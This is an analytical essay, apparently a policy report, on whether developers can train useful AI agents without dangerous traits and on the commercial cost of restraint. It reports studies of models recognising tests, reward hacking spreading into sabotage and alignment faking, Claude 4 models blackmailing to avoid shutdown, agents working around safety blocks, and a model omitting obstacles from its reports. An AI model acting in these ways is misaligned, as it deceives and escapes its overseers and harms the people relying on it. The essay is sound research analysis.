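Most of the arguments so far depend on the technical question of whether developers can train a model to do what customers pay for without also teaching it to deceive its overseers. If they can do so cheaply, a company could leave out the risky capability and keep its products. Otherwise, holding back means giving up sales.

A developer might try to leave out self-knowledge, since few customers ask for it. But customers are paying for agency, so a developer that sells agents can only try to remove the deception and cheating that may come with it.

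### What self-knowledge is good for

Customers would miss some kinds of self-knowledge. A model that knows its limits can tell a user that it can't open a damaged file instead of inventing the contents. An agent also has to track its budget. If it has used 900,000 of its million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), it should start finishing the job rather than open another hundred files. It can't use tools well unless it knows which ones it has and what they affect. A bank whose agent talks to customers wants it to describe its role and follow its rules consistently, which is easier if the model has a stable idea of what it is.

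A developer could supply much of the information a model needs for its work without training the model on it. Ordinary software can show the model the date, the list of tools and the remaining budget at each step. The model can use these facts without knowing how its developer scores it during training or what a safety test looks like. So a developer could try to keep the facts a model needs for its work and leave out those about how people train and check it.

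The useful and dangerous capabilities overlap, though. An agent that is about to delete a database needs to know whether the database is real, as Claude's break-ins showed. The same ability lets a model recognise when it is being tested.

Some safety training relies on self-knowledge too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional scenario when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. They think the model was partly stepping outside the character that its safety training had given it. A model that didn't know it was Claude would presumably learn less from training about how Claude behaves.

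### Measuring situational awareness

In 2024, Laine, Chughtai, Betley and colleagues published an early large benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset. It has more than 13,000 questions across seven kinds of task, which measure whether models can recognise their own writing, predict their own behaviour and tell tests from real use, among other things. All 16 models tested beat chance, but the best was well short of human performance on some tasks.

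Models' self-knowledge scores correlated only moderately with their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models trained as chat assistants also scored higher on self-knowledge than the raw text predictors they were built from, though they knew no more about the world. So self-knowledge was partly distinct from general ability, and some of it seems to have come from the chat training.

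*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is more sceptical. It cites the correlation with MMLU as a reason to doubt that the dataset measures situational awareness specifically, and it calls the overall evidence conflicted. A model that recognises a public benchmark may have memorised it, and one that describes its own habits may be repeating a learned response. Models failed the situational awareness tasks in a 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, which the review considers unusually well designed.

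These are good reasons to doubt that models can introspect. They matter less for safety testing, because a model that has only memorised what benchmarks look like can still behave differently when it recognises one.

Recent work has therefore concentrated on evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about every record, such as whether someone would act on the answer or only score it. If four of five replies pointed to a test, the record scored 0.8.

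They then calculated how often a model would give the higher score to the test if it saw one randomly chosen test and one randomly chosen real record. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three companies did best:

| Company | Oldest to newest model tested |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
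| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being prompted. They also found that every model rated records of Claude's work as more like real use than records of other models' work. Which model appeared in a record explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the real records seemed, so small differences between companies mean little. The rise within each company is more informative, although it is based on only two or three models per company.

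### Recent models notice more tests

Developers also count how often a model, in the reasoning it writes before acting, mentions being tested. They publish the results in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that year, often understood when people were testing it. According to Li and colleagues, the share of tests in which it said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

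OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its September release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 50.6%. In November, OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested. The evidence doesn't establish that, but it is hard to dispute that evaluation awareness is increasing.

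But OpenAI also tracks a broader behavior, in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. GPT-6 Astra did this more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some tests and less on others.

Counting how often models mention being tested probably misses some cases where they are aware of a test. Li and colleagues note that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of them.

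Reasoning about graders is the best current example of a capability that arises as a by-product of training, since nobody seems to have set out to teach it. Li and colleagues cite work by Schoen and Nitishinskaya in which OpenAI's o3 began reasoning about its graders after reinforcement learning aimed only at capabilities. OpenAI also saw such reasoning increase slightly during Astra's training, by an amount that depended on the tasks.

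A developer can respond by making the tests more realistic instead of limiting what the model knows. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and had each model produce a new next step. Suspicion of being tested appeared in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's responses and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Astra's rate is far below the rate in Apollo's tests, but the tasks differed too much for a direct comparison.

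Researchers can also find signals inside a model that it has recognized a test, and weaken them during the test. Several groups have shown that this changes how models behave, which is good evidence that recognition affects behavior rather than just accompanying it. Both approaches improve the test without changing the product, so developers give up little by using them, but the model keeps its situational awareness.

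### Removing knowledge from the training data

A developer can prevent a model from acquiring certain knowledge by filtering the text it learns from. This works well for some subjects.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep models from learning about biological weapons. The researchers used simple rules and a machine-learning classifier to remove relevant documents, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models lacked the targeted knowledge and showed no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. The knowledge was also hard to teach them later, even with 300 million tokens of text on the subject. But they could still use the missing information when it appeared in a prompt.

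Deleting whole documents from the training data also removes useful text. A filter aimed at medicine might discard a cyclist's entire biography because of two paragraphs about a broken hip. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as deleting documents did, with less harm to the model's other abilities. The effect was greater in larger models. The largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

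That trend is encouraging for developers, since many safety techniques seem to work best on small models. But the models in these experiments were far smaller than the ones companies sell.

Other researchers would rather keep the knowledge and control where in the network it is stored. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine a subject to one part of a network during training, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. The method is meant to help when a filter misses some of the relevant text. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Anthropic studied a related method that puts knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses into modules that can be switched on or off. A company could then switch off a biology module for most customers and leave it on for vetted biologists.

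None of these experiments removed self-knowledge, which would probably be harder to remove. Programmers ask models how to build AI systems, and AI companies use their own models for research, so a filter that removed text about AI would damage some of the most valuable products. A developer could filter out only descriptions of training methods and safety tests, but AI researchers need many of those too.

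A filter also can't remove what a model infers during a task. A model that notices an invented company's implausible email addresses may be drawing on its knowledge of companies and email, not on anything it has read about AI. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use facts from the prompt, and a test environment contains many facts about the test. Models can also learn about their situation through practice on graded tasks, and possibly by detecting interference with their own internal activity, which LawZero found they can do.

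If the sceptics are right that models recognise public benchmarks mainly because they have read them, removing those benchmarks and discussions of them from the training data should make models worse at spotting tests, with very little effect on anything customers want. Researchers could check this cheaply, by the standards of the field, by training one model with the filter and one without, and comparing how well they spot familiar tests, spot new ones and do ordinary work. If the filtered model recognised new tests just as well as the unfiltered one, developers would know that filtering isn't enough.

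### How agents learn to cheat

The best evidence that training for agency can have harmful by-products is a November 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Reward hacking means getting the reward without doing the intended work, for example by altering tests. The researchers gave a model information about such shortcuts, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the shortcuts worked.

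The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developer's aims and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats but not when it acted as an agent.

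This shows that training for results can produce deception as well as cheating. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the researchers told the model about the shortcuts and chose tasks where the shortcuts would work.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that misalignment increased when models began to reward hack, but not in training runs where the model never learned to hack. This suggests that training models to get results is fairly harmless unless it rewards cheating. If so, a developer could keep training agents and focus on building graders that are hard to fool. But nobody knows how to write a perfect grader for a job that lasts a day, and longer jobs give models more chances to cheat.

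Anthropic's 2025 study found that developers could reduce the wider misalignment by preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that shortcuts were acceptable in this exercise. The last method, inoculation prompting, is based on the idea that a model learns to break rules in general only when it cheats against its developer's wishes. It reduced the wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model kept hacking almost every time. *Shallow Beliefs* also found that inoculated models scored about as well as models that had never hacked.

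But inoculation doesn't stop the cheating, so it doesn't help a customer who wants working software. It can also fail if the developer changes the method slightly. *Shallow Beliefs* tried to get the same effect by training a model on artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this belief and defended it in debate, but it still became misaligned when it learned to hack.

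More seriously, some of these fixes may only appear to work. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment so that it appears only in particular contexts. A developer that tested its model only in other contexts would wrongly conclude that it had separated agency from misbehaviour.

### Teaching agents to behave

In a different failure, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down when the company put them in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether other parts of training had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which at the time consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. When the model had to act in an unfamiliar dilemma, it fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about hostile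 AI.

That conclusion is encouraging for developers who want to keep selling agents, because it means the blackmail came from safety training that lagged behind the agentic training, not from the agentic training itself.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%.

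They then reached the same result with 28 times less data, using quite different conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice. The model never has to act in these conversations, so it can't have behaved better as an agent by memorising the test. It also did best on a broader set of alignment tests. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave).

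Stories and documents about well-behaved AI also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness, which partly addresses the worry a developer might have that training for results would erase earlier gains. But harmlessness training pulls in the same direction as the stories, and training on difficult coding tasks might not.

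Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Those models have remained among the best-selling coding agents, so the techniques can't have ruined their performance. A controlled comparison of coding ability with and without the techniques would be much better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues only tested a limited set of situations, and they don't claim that the techniques would stop a model from learning to reward hack where its training encourages it. Despite the progress on blackmail, Anthropic found in a follow-up that newer models from several developers altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled transcripts in simulated workplaces.

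### Better agents that misbehave less

GPT-6 Astra offers a test closer to commercial conditions. OpenAI describes it as the most capable model it had broadly released, and also as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company changed its training at several stages, from the mix of text at the start to the grading in reinforcement learning, and it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. The differences in OpenAI's tests were large:

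| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried again or looked for a way round after a safety check blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Carried on despite a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside a very hard hacking exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in replayed coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

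OpenAI created the tests in the first two rows after it finished training Astra, so it can't have trained the model to pass them. Together, the results suggest that a developer can make an agent more capable while reducing its misbehaviour. If misbehaviour were an unavoidable part of agentic capability, Astra should have done worse than Sol.

Better behaviour may still lower a model's measured success rate. In the hacking exercise, Astra solved the assigned problem honestly only 1.3% of the time, so a buyer who counted only successes might have preferred a model that cheated.

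Evaluation awareness makes all of these results harder to trust. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and Astra often recognised the tests, so Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI partly addressed this problem by looking only at replayed coding tasks in which neither model had voiced suspicion. Astra still did about 57% fewer seriously objectionable things than Sol, so its better record is unlikely to come only from tests it openly recognised. But the comparison can't detect suspicion that a model keeps out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning was a less reliable guide to its misbehaviour than Sol's.

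The same uncertainty affects bad results. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which it appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. But Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the institute couldn't tell how much this influenced it. Astra would be much less dangerous than these results suggest if it attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, but not if it sometimes mistook real targets for fake ones.

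The improvement also didn't continue in the next version. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests should become more misleading as models improve.

### How separable each capability is

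Removing an ability is different from making a model less inclined to use it. The filtering experiments produced models that didn't know the biology. Kutasov and colleagues, and OpenAI, produced models that misbehave less but are as able to deceive as before, or more so. Their results support selling better-behaved agents, but they don't show how a developer could decline to train the dangerous abilities and still have an agent. This is the main weakness of the evidence for anyone who doubts that good behaviour in tests will last, though it hardly matters to anyone who thinks it will.

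In the table, "shown" means an experiment removed the item with little loss of other abilities. "Suggested" means the evidence indicates that the item can be removed, but either doesn't measure the effect on other abilities or depends on tests that the model may recognise.

| What the developer would leave out | What it would keep | Separability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons | General ability | Shown, in models much smaller than commercial ones |
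| Facts about how developers train and test models | Knowledge of its tools, limits and budget | Untested; the filtering experiments covered other subjects |
| The ability to recognise a test | The ability to judge real situations | Untested, and recent models recognise tests more often |
| Blackmail and sabotage by agents | Agentic capability | Suggested by Anthropic's and OpenAI's results |
| Reward hacking, and the wider misalignment that can follow it | Gains from outcome-based reinforcement learning | Suggested; prevention depends on graders that are hard to fool |
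| Planning skill that would help a model deceive people | The ability to finish long tasks | Untested; current methods change behaviour, not skill |
| Hacking skill | Ordinary programming | Untested in the biology and medicine experiments, and the two overlap heavily |

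## What holding back would cost a developer

When a developer can't separate a dangerous capability from a useful one, holding back means giving up some of both. The developer would lose sales, its research would slow, and it could lose its lead. It would also have trouble with investors, staff and suppliers who are counting on growth. Anthropic's figures are the most useful for estimating these losses, because the company is preparing to sell shares on the Nasdaq and has had to publish its accounts. It filed a prospectus on October 26, 2026, and added its third-quarter results a week later.

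### Lost sales

Rijo (2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*) reports that the company's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Anthropic took in more in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025. The table adds growth rates from Hobart (2026, *Understanding Anthropic*) and third-quarter results from Nolan (2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

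| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | 132% | about −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | $974 million |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | −$567 million |

It is harder to tell how much of this money comes from agents. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the biggest driver of growth and says that its sales passed an annual rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026. gu-log's *Anthropic Just Raised $30 Billion* (2026) puts the annual rate for the whole company at $14 billion at that time, so Claude Code made up about 18%. The share for all agents must have been higher, because many customers build their own agents on Claude and pay for the model directly. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports that usage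 charges made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, but those charges cover one-line questions as well as agents' work, so 80% isn't the agents' share. Half is a reasonable assumption for a rough estimate.

Agents probably matter more to Anthropic's growth than to its current sales. According to Hobart, corporate users of Claude Code at the 95th percentile spend about 20 times as much a month as corporate users who don't use it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's net revenue retention is about 900%, so customers from a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much. Chatbot use seems unlikely to explain an increase that large.

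OpenAI would have a similar amount to lose. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the two companies' combined revenue at about $100 billion a year. Anthropic's second- and third-quarter sales work out at $46 billion and $68 billion a year, so OpenAI's were probably between $32 billion and $54 billion. OpenAI has reportedly put off selling its own shares until 2027, so its accounts are less open to inspection.

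Google is in a much more comfortable position because it could lose every customer for its agents and still have one of the world's largest advertising businesses. It would also earn money from agents even if it built none, because it owns part of Anthropic, resells Claude and has a contract to supply Anthropic with about $121 billion of cloud computing.

### Slower research

Agents also do much of the work inside AI companies. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, up from a few per cent before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and ignores its quality.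 In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

These gains seem to depend on agency. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, although by the end of that period engineers could paste in code from a chatbot. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Models also became better programmers in those years, so agency doesn't explain all of the increase. Still, a developer that went back to chatbots would probably lose most of it.

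Producing four times as much code speeds up research by less than four times, because experiments still need computing time and, Anthropic says, human review of code has become a bottleneck. METR estimated in November that AI accounts for about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement. If so, without AI the company would progress at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of twice that rate, and would need about 20 months to make the progress it now makes in a year. That handicap is serious but much smaller than the staff's own estimate implies.

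Agents may soon make a bigger difference by choosing which experiments to run. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, where a model designs experiments and draws conclusions while a fixed coding agent runs them. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. On work like this, a company that relied on its researchers' judgement would need more than twice as much computing power to learn the same things. The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

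Eight tasks are a small sample, and they leave out much of a researcher's job, such as deciding which problems are worth solving. In an earlier test at Anthropic, the results depended heavily on which of the researchers' decisions were compared with Claude's. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. In the spring, at least, researchers would have lost a lot by handing over every decision.

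A developer that gave up agents for the sake of safety would also slow down its safety research. Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In one experiment, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. On a scale where 0% is the weak supervisor's performance and 100% is the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers, two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

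In the same passage of the prospectus, Anthropic also warns that a misaligned model could undermine the research it does or introduce flaws into the training of later models. The warning supports restraint, because if either happened, some of the apparent speed would be worthless, and a company that had relied on people instead would have lost less than it seemed.

### Losing the lead

The leading companies' models are usually only a few months apart, so a short delay can lose a developer first place. Anthropic says that the length of the tasks models can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, a rival four months ahead would have agents that could handle tasks twice as long. At TasteVal's three-month doubling time, the developer would be behind by a factor of about 2.5 (2^(4/3)).

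Neither figure translates directly into sales. A customer whose jobs take an hour gains little from an agent that can work for two days instead of one, but a customer who wants to automate a week's work may switch immediately.

Anthropic's third quarter suggests how buyers respond when a company's models fall behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the drop in growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. If Anthropic had kept growing at 144%, it would have taken in $28 billion instead of $17 billion.

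Most of that difference probably had other causes. A company can't more than double its sales every quarter for long, and Anthropic was short of computing power. Mowshowitz also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and claims that demand falls in the summer. Astra didn't come out until September. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in three months, so customers evidently don't all leave when a rival pulls ahead.

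Customers expect to pay less as competition increases. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks.

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, quotes the company's admission that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz, discussing the same document, says that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims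 it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the November version that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules. Deutscher notes that the company is considering requiring people to review and approve some research tasks that its models now carry out automatically. This modest restraint would slow research, but customers would see no difference in the product.

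These statements show what Anthropic believes, or at least what its lawyers want to disclose to investors. Companies have a legal reason to list everything that might hurt their business, so we can't judge from a warning about falling behind how likely that is or how much it would cost. The claim about closing the loop matters more because it is about the company's strategy. If Mowshowitz has read it correctly, Anthropic would have to change its business plan before it could decline to automate AI research.

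### Contracts, investors and staff

Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion by the time of its third-quarter filing, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. Leases with Google and the chip designer Broadcom make up almost a third of the total, according to Deutscher, and deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are worth more than $100 billion each. Rijo says the spending will take place over about two decades.

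A company that holds back could lose its customers long before it can cancel these contracts. Franzen points out that much of Anthropic's revenue comes with no long-term commitment, while Anthropic must pay some suppliers even for computing power it doesn't use. A single equipment lease will cost about $125 billion over five years, or $25 billion a year. If Anthropic lost half its third-quarter sales, that lease would take up about three-quarters of what remained. Missing certain payments could also put the company in default on other agreements and cut off its access to the computers it needs.

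The contracts have changed the cost of holding back more than the growth in sales has. If giving up agents halved Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, sales would only fall back to their spring level, still nearly twice those of the first quarter. But its purchase commitments, which are part of the $895 billion, grew nearly sixfold in nine months, from $55 billion to roughly $314 billion. Holding back would have been much cheaper a year earlier, and each new contract makes it more expensive.

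Anthropic might find it easy to sell some of that computing power, if its contracts allow it. In the third quarter, it paid $5.0 billion for computing under short-term deals, which cost much more than its usual ones, because demand was higher than it had expected. Another company facing unexpected demand might take over capacity that Anthropic no longer needed. But the most likely buyers would be rivals that wanted to run agents.

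Anthropic's investors have limited power to object. The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the directors. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The founders would therefore find it hard to claim that shareholders wouldn't let them give up a profitable product.

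But investors can still refuse to provide more money. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion so far, and Deutscher reports that it hopes its share sale will at least match the $86.2 billion SpaceX raised. People who buy shares at such prices expect growth. Brookhart and colleagues thought in July that Anthropic might become the first company worth $6 trillion, and that it would invest its profits in new models to extend its lead. If Anthropic gave up agents, it would have to find investors with quite different expectations.

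Restraint could drive away some researchers and attract others. Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026 for about 5,300 people, an average of more than $400,000 each. A fall in the share price would cost employees a lot of money, and rivals could offer them more. But Amodei says responsible practices help with recruiting, and Coxon left the company because he thought it was racing. Nobody has tested how many researchers would go each way when the product at stake brings in half the revenue.

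### A worked estimate

Take a company the size of Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, with revenue of $17 billion, and suppose that:

- half of its revenue depends on agents;
- its revenue would otherwise keep growing by 47% a quarter;
- its rivals don't hold back;
- its costs stay the same.

If the company stopped selling agents, it would lose $8.5 billion a quarter. That estimate depends heavily on the assumption about agents' share. The loss would be about $3.1 billion if the true share were 18%, and $13.6 billion if it were 80%.

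With $8.5 billion less revenue, Anthropic's operating loss would have been about $9 billion instead of $567 million. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit, enough to cover quarterly losses of that size for about four years. Letting its short-term computing deals lapse could reduce the loss to about $4 billion if all $5.0 billion of that computing was for running agents. But some of it may have been for research, and payments on the long-term contracts will rise. Customers who went to a rival for agents might also take the rest of their business with them.

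Now suppose that the company keeps its agents but stops improving them for a quarter, and that its sales stop growing as a result. Its revenue stays at $17 billion instead of rising to $25 billion, a loss of $8 billion in that quarter. When growth resumes, the company remains a quarter behind where it would have been, and the loss continues. Over a year it adds up to the difference between the revenue the company would have had in the fourth quarter and its revenue today:

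17 × 1.47⁴ − 17 ≈ $62 billion

With growth of 20% a quarter, the same calculation gives $18 billion. Growth has already fallen from 144% to 47%, so the lower figure may be more accurate. Executives who expect very fast growth will see even a short pause as extremely expensive. The estimate is also based on sales stopping entirely, which is unlikely because the company would still have a good product and many potential customers who hadn't tried it.

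A four-month delay in capability would leave the developer behind by the factor of 2.5 calculated earlier. Some of the lost sales would come from customers leaving because the developer had fallen behind, so adding all the figures together would count some losses twice.

A company that also gave up agents in its own research would keep falling further behind. Based on METR's estimate, it would make only 60% as much progress as before, so after a year it would be almost five months further behind. A company that stopped selling agents but kept using them internally would avoid this loss, but most of the danger that training restraint is meant to remove would remain.

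### Smaller and shared restraint

Most developers that wanted to hold back would give up much less than all their agents. The table uses the same company, with made-up figures for how much of its revenue depends on each capability.

| What the developer does | Assumption | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|
| Sells no agents | Half of revenue depends on them | $8.5 billion a quarter |
| Limits agents to jobs of a day or less | A fifth of agent revenue comes from longer jobs | $1.7 billion a quarter |
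| Leaves out advanced hacking skill | 2% of revenue depends on it | $0.3 billion a quarter |
| Starts training its next model six weeks late | Sales growth stops for all six weeks | $4 billion in the quarter |
| Requires people to approve its own AI research tasks | Customers notice no difference | None at first |

A company that limited its agents to one-day jobs would give up a small part of its current sales and perhaps most of the sales it plans to make later. Franzen reports that Anthropic wants Claude to take on assignments lasting weeks, with millions of copies eventually working at once.

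The estimated cost of removing hacking skill assumes that developers can do so without making the model a worse programmer, which nobody has shown. If the model also got worse at ordinary programming, the cost could approach that of giving up coding agents. Leaving out facts about safety tests should lose a developer almost no sales.

The figure for the six-week delay is close to a maximum, because the company would go on selling its existing models and most of the effect on sales would come months later, if at all. A six-week delay would put it behind by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2.5 for four months. Anthropic has delayed a model for about six weeks, and presumably thought it could bear the cost.

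If the company's main rivals held back in the same way, customers would have fewer alternatives and no company would lose its position. Anthropic's own account suggests that sales might keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Favaro and Clark wrote that the economy was still early in adopting existing models and that they would expect major changes even if capabilities froze. On that view, the $8 billion cost of a one-quarter stall comes mostly from customers who would choose a rival's better model, and a shared pause would remove much of that cost.

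Research would still slow down, but at every company in the agreement. If the agreement left out Chinese developers, the main remaining disadvantage would be that companies outside it could catch up. The agreement would also have to cover the same capability at every company. If Anthropic limited its agents to jobs of a day or less while OpenAI only delayed a model by six weeks, customers with longer jobs would still leave Anthropic.

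Shared restraint would help less with the computing contracts. A company holding back alone might sell its spare computing power to rivals, but if every company held back, there would be few buyers. Suppose a pause kept Anthropic's revenue at $68 billion a year. Its $895 billion of commitments, spread evenly over 20 years, come to about $45 billion a year, which would leave $23 billion for everything else. In the first half of 2026, its costs other than computing and infrastructure ran at about $16 billion a year. Anthropic could probably manage on those terms, although the actual payments will be heavier in some years than in others.

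An agreement to stop selling agents would be much harder to afford. Half of $68 billion is $34 billion, which is less than the average yearly cost of the commitments alone. Anthropic would have to renegotiate its contracts or find another source of income. Its suppliers might prefer delayed payment to a bankrupt customer, and Amazon and Google would have a further reason to agree because they own shares in Anthropic.

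## Would rivals take the place of a developer that held back?

A company that gave up agents might lose billions of dollars, and a competitor might build the same agents a few months later anyway. Many people at the leading companies expect this, and economists and philosophers have modelled it. They disagree about whether one developer's restraint would do any good, mostly because they make different assumptions about how much danger one more company in the race adds.

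### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100. If only one races, that firm takes the whole prize. Otherwise they split it. Each firm would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, whichever of them caused it. The chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither races, 10% if one does and 12% if both do.

If firm B races, firm A can expect 50 − 0.12 × 1,000 = −70 from racing too. If A held back, it would win no prize and still face a 10% chance of catastrophe, for an expected payoff of −100, so A does better by racing. If B holds back, A can expect 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 = 0 from racing and 50 from holding back, so A does better by holding back. The second column of the table shows the payoffs with lower risks of 4% and 6%.

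| What the firms do | Value to A with risks of 10% and 12% | Value to A with risks of 4% and 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B holds back | 0 | 60 |
| Both race | −70 | −10 |
| A holds back, B races | −100 | −40 |

With the higher risks, this is an assurance game. A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 37.5% chance that B will, so believable information about B may be enough to persuade it. With the lower risks, it is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whatever B does, so it would have no reason to hold back even if it fully believed B's promise to do so. Both firms would still prefer the payoff of 50 from both holding back to the −10 from both racing, but only enforcement could bring that about.

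Racing raises a firm's payoff by 50 in every case, and each percentage point of added risk lowers it by 10. A firm should therefore race only if its own racing adds less than five points to the risk. In both examples, the second racer adds two points, so a firm that is sure its rival will race should race too. If a second racer instead raised the risk from 10% to 20%, A would get −150 from racing and −100 from holding back, so it should hold back even though its rival races.

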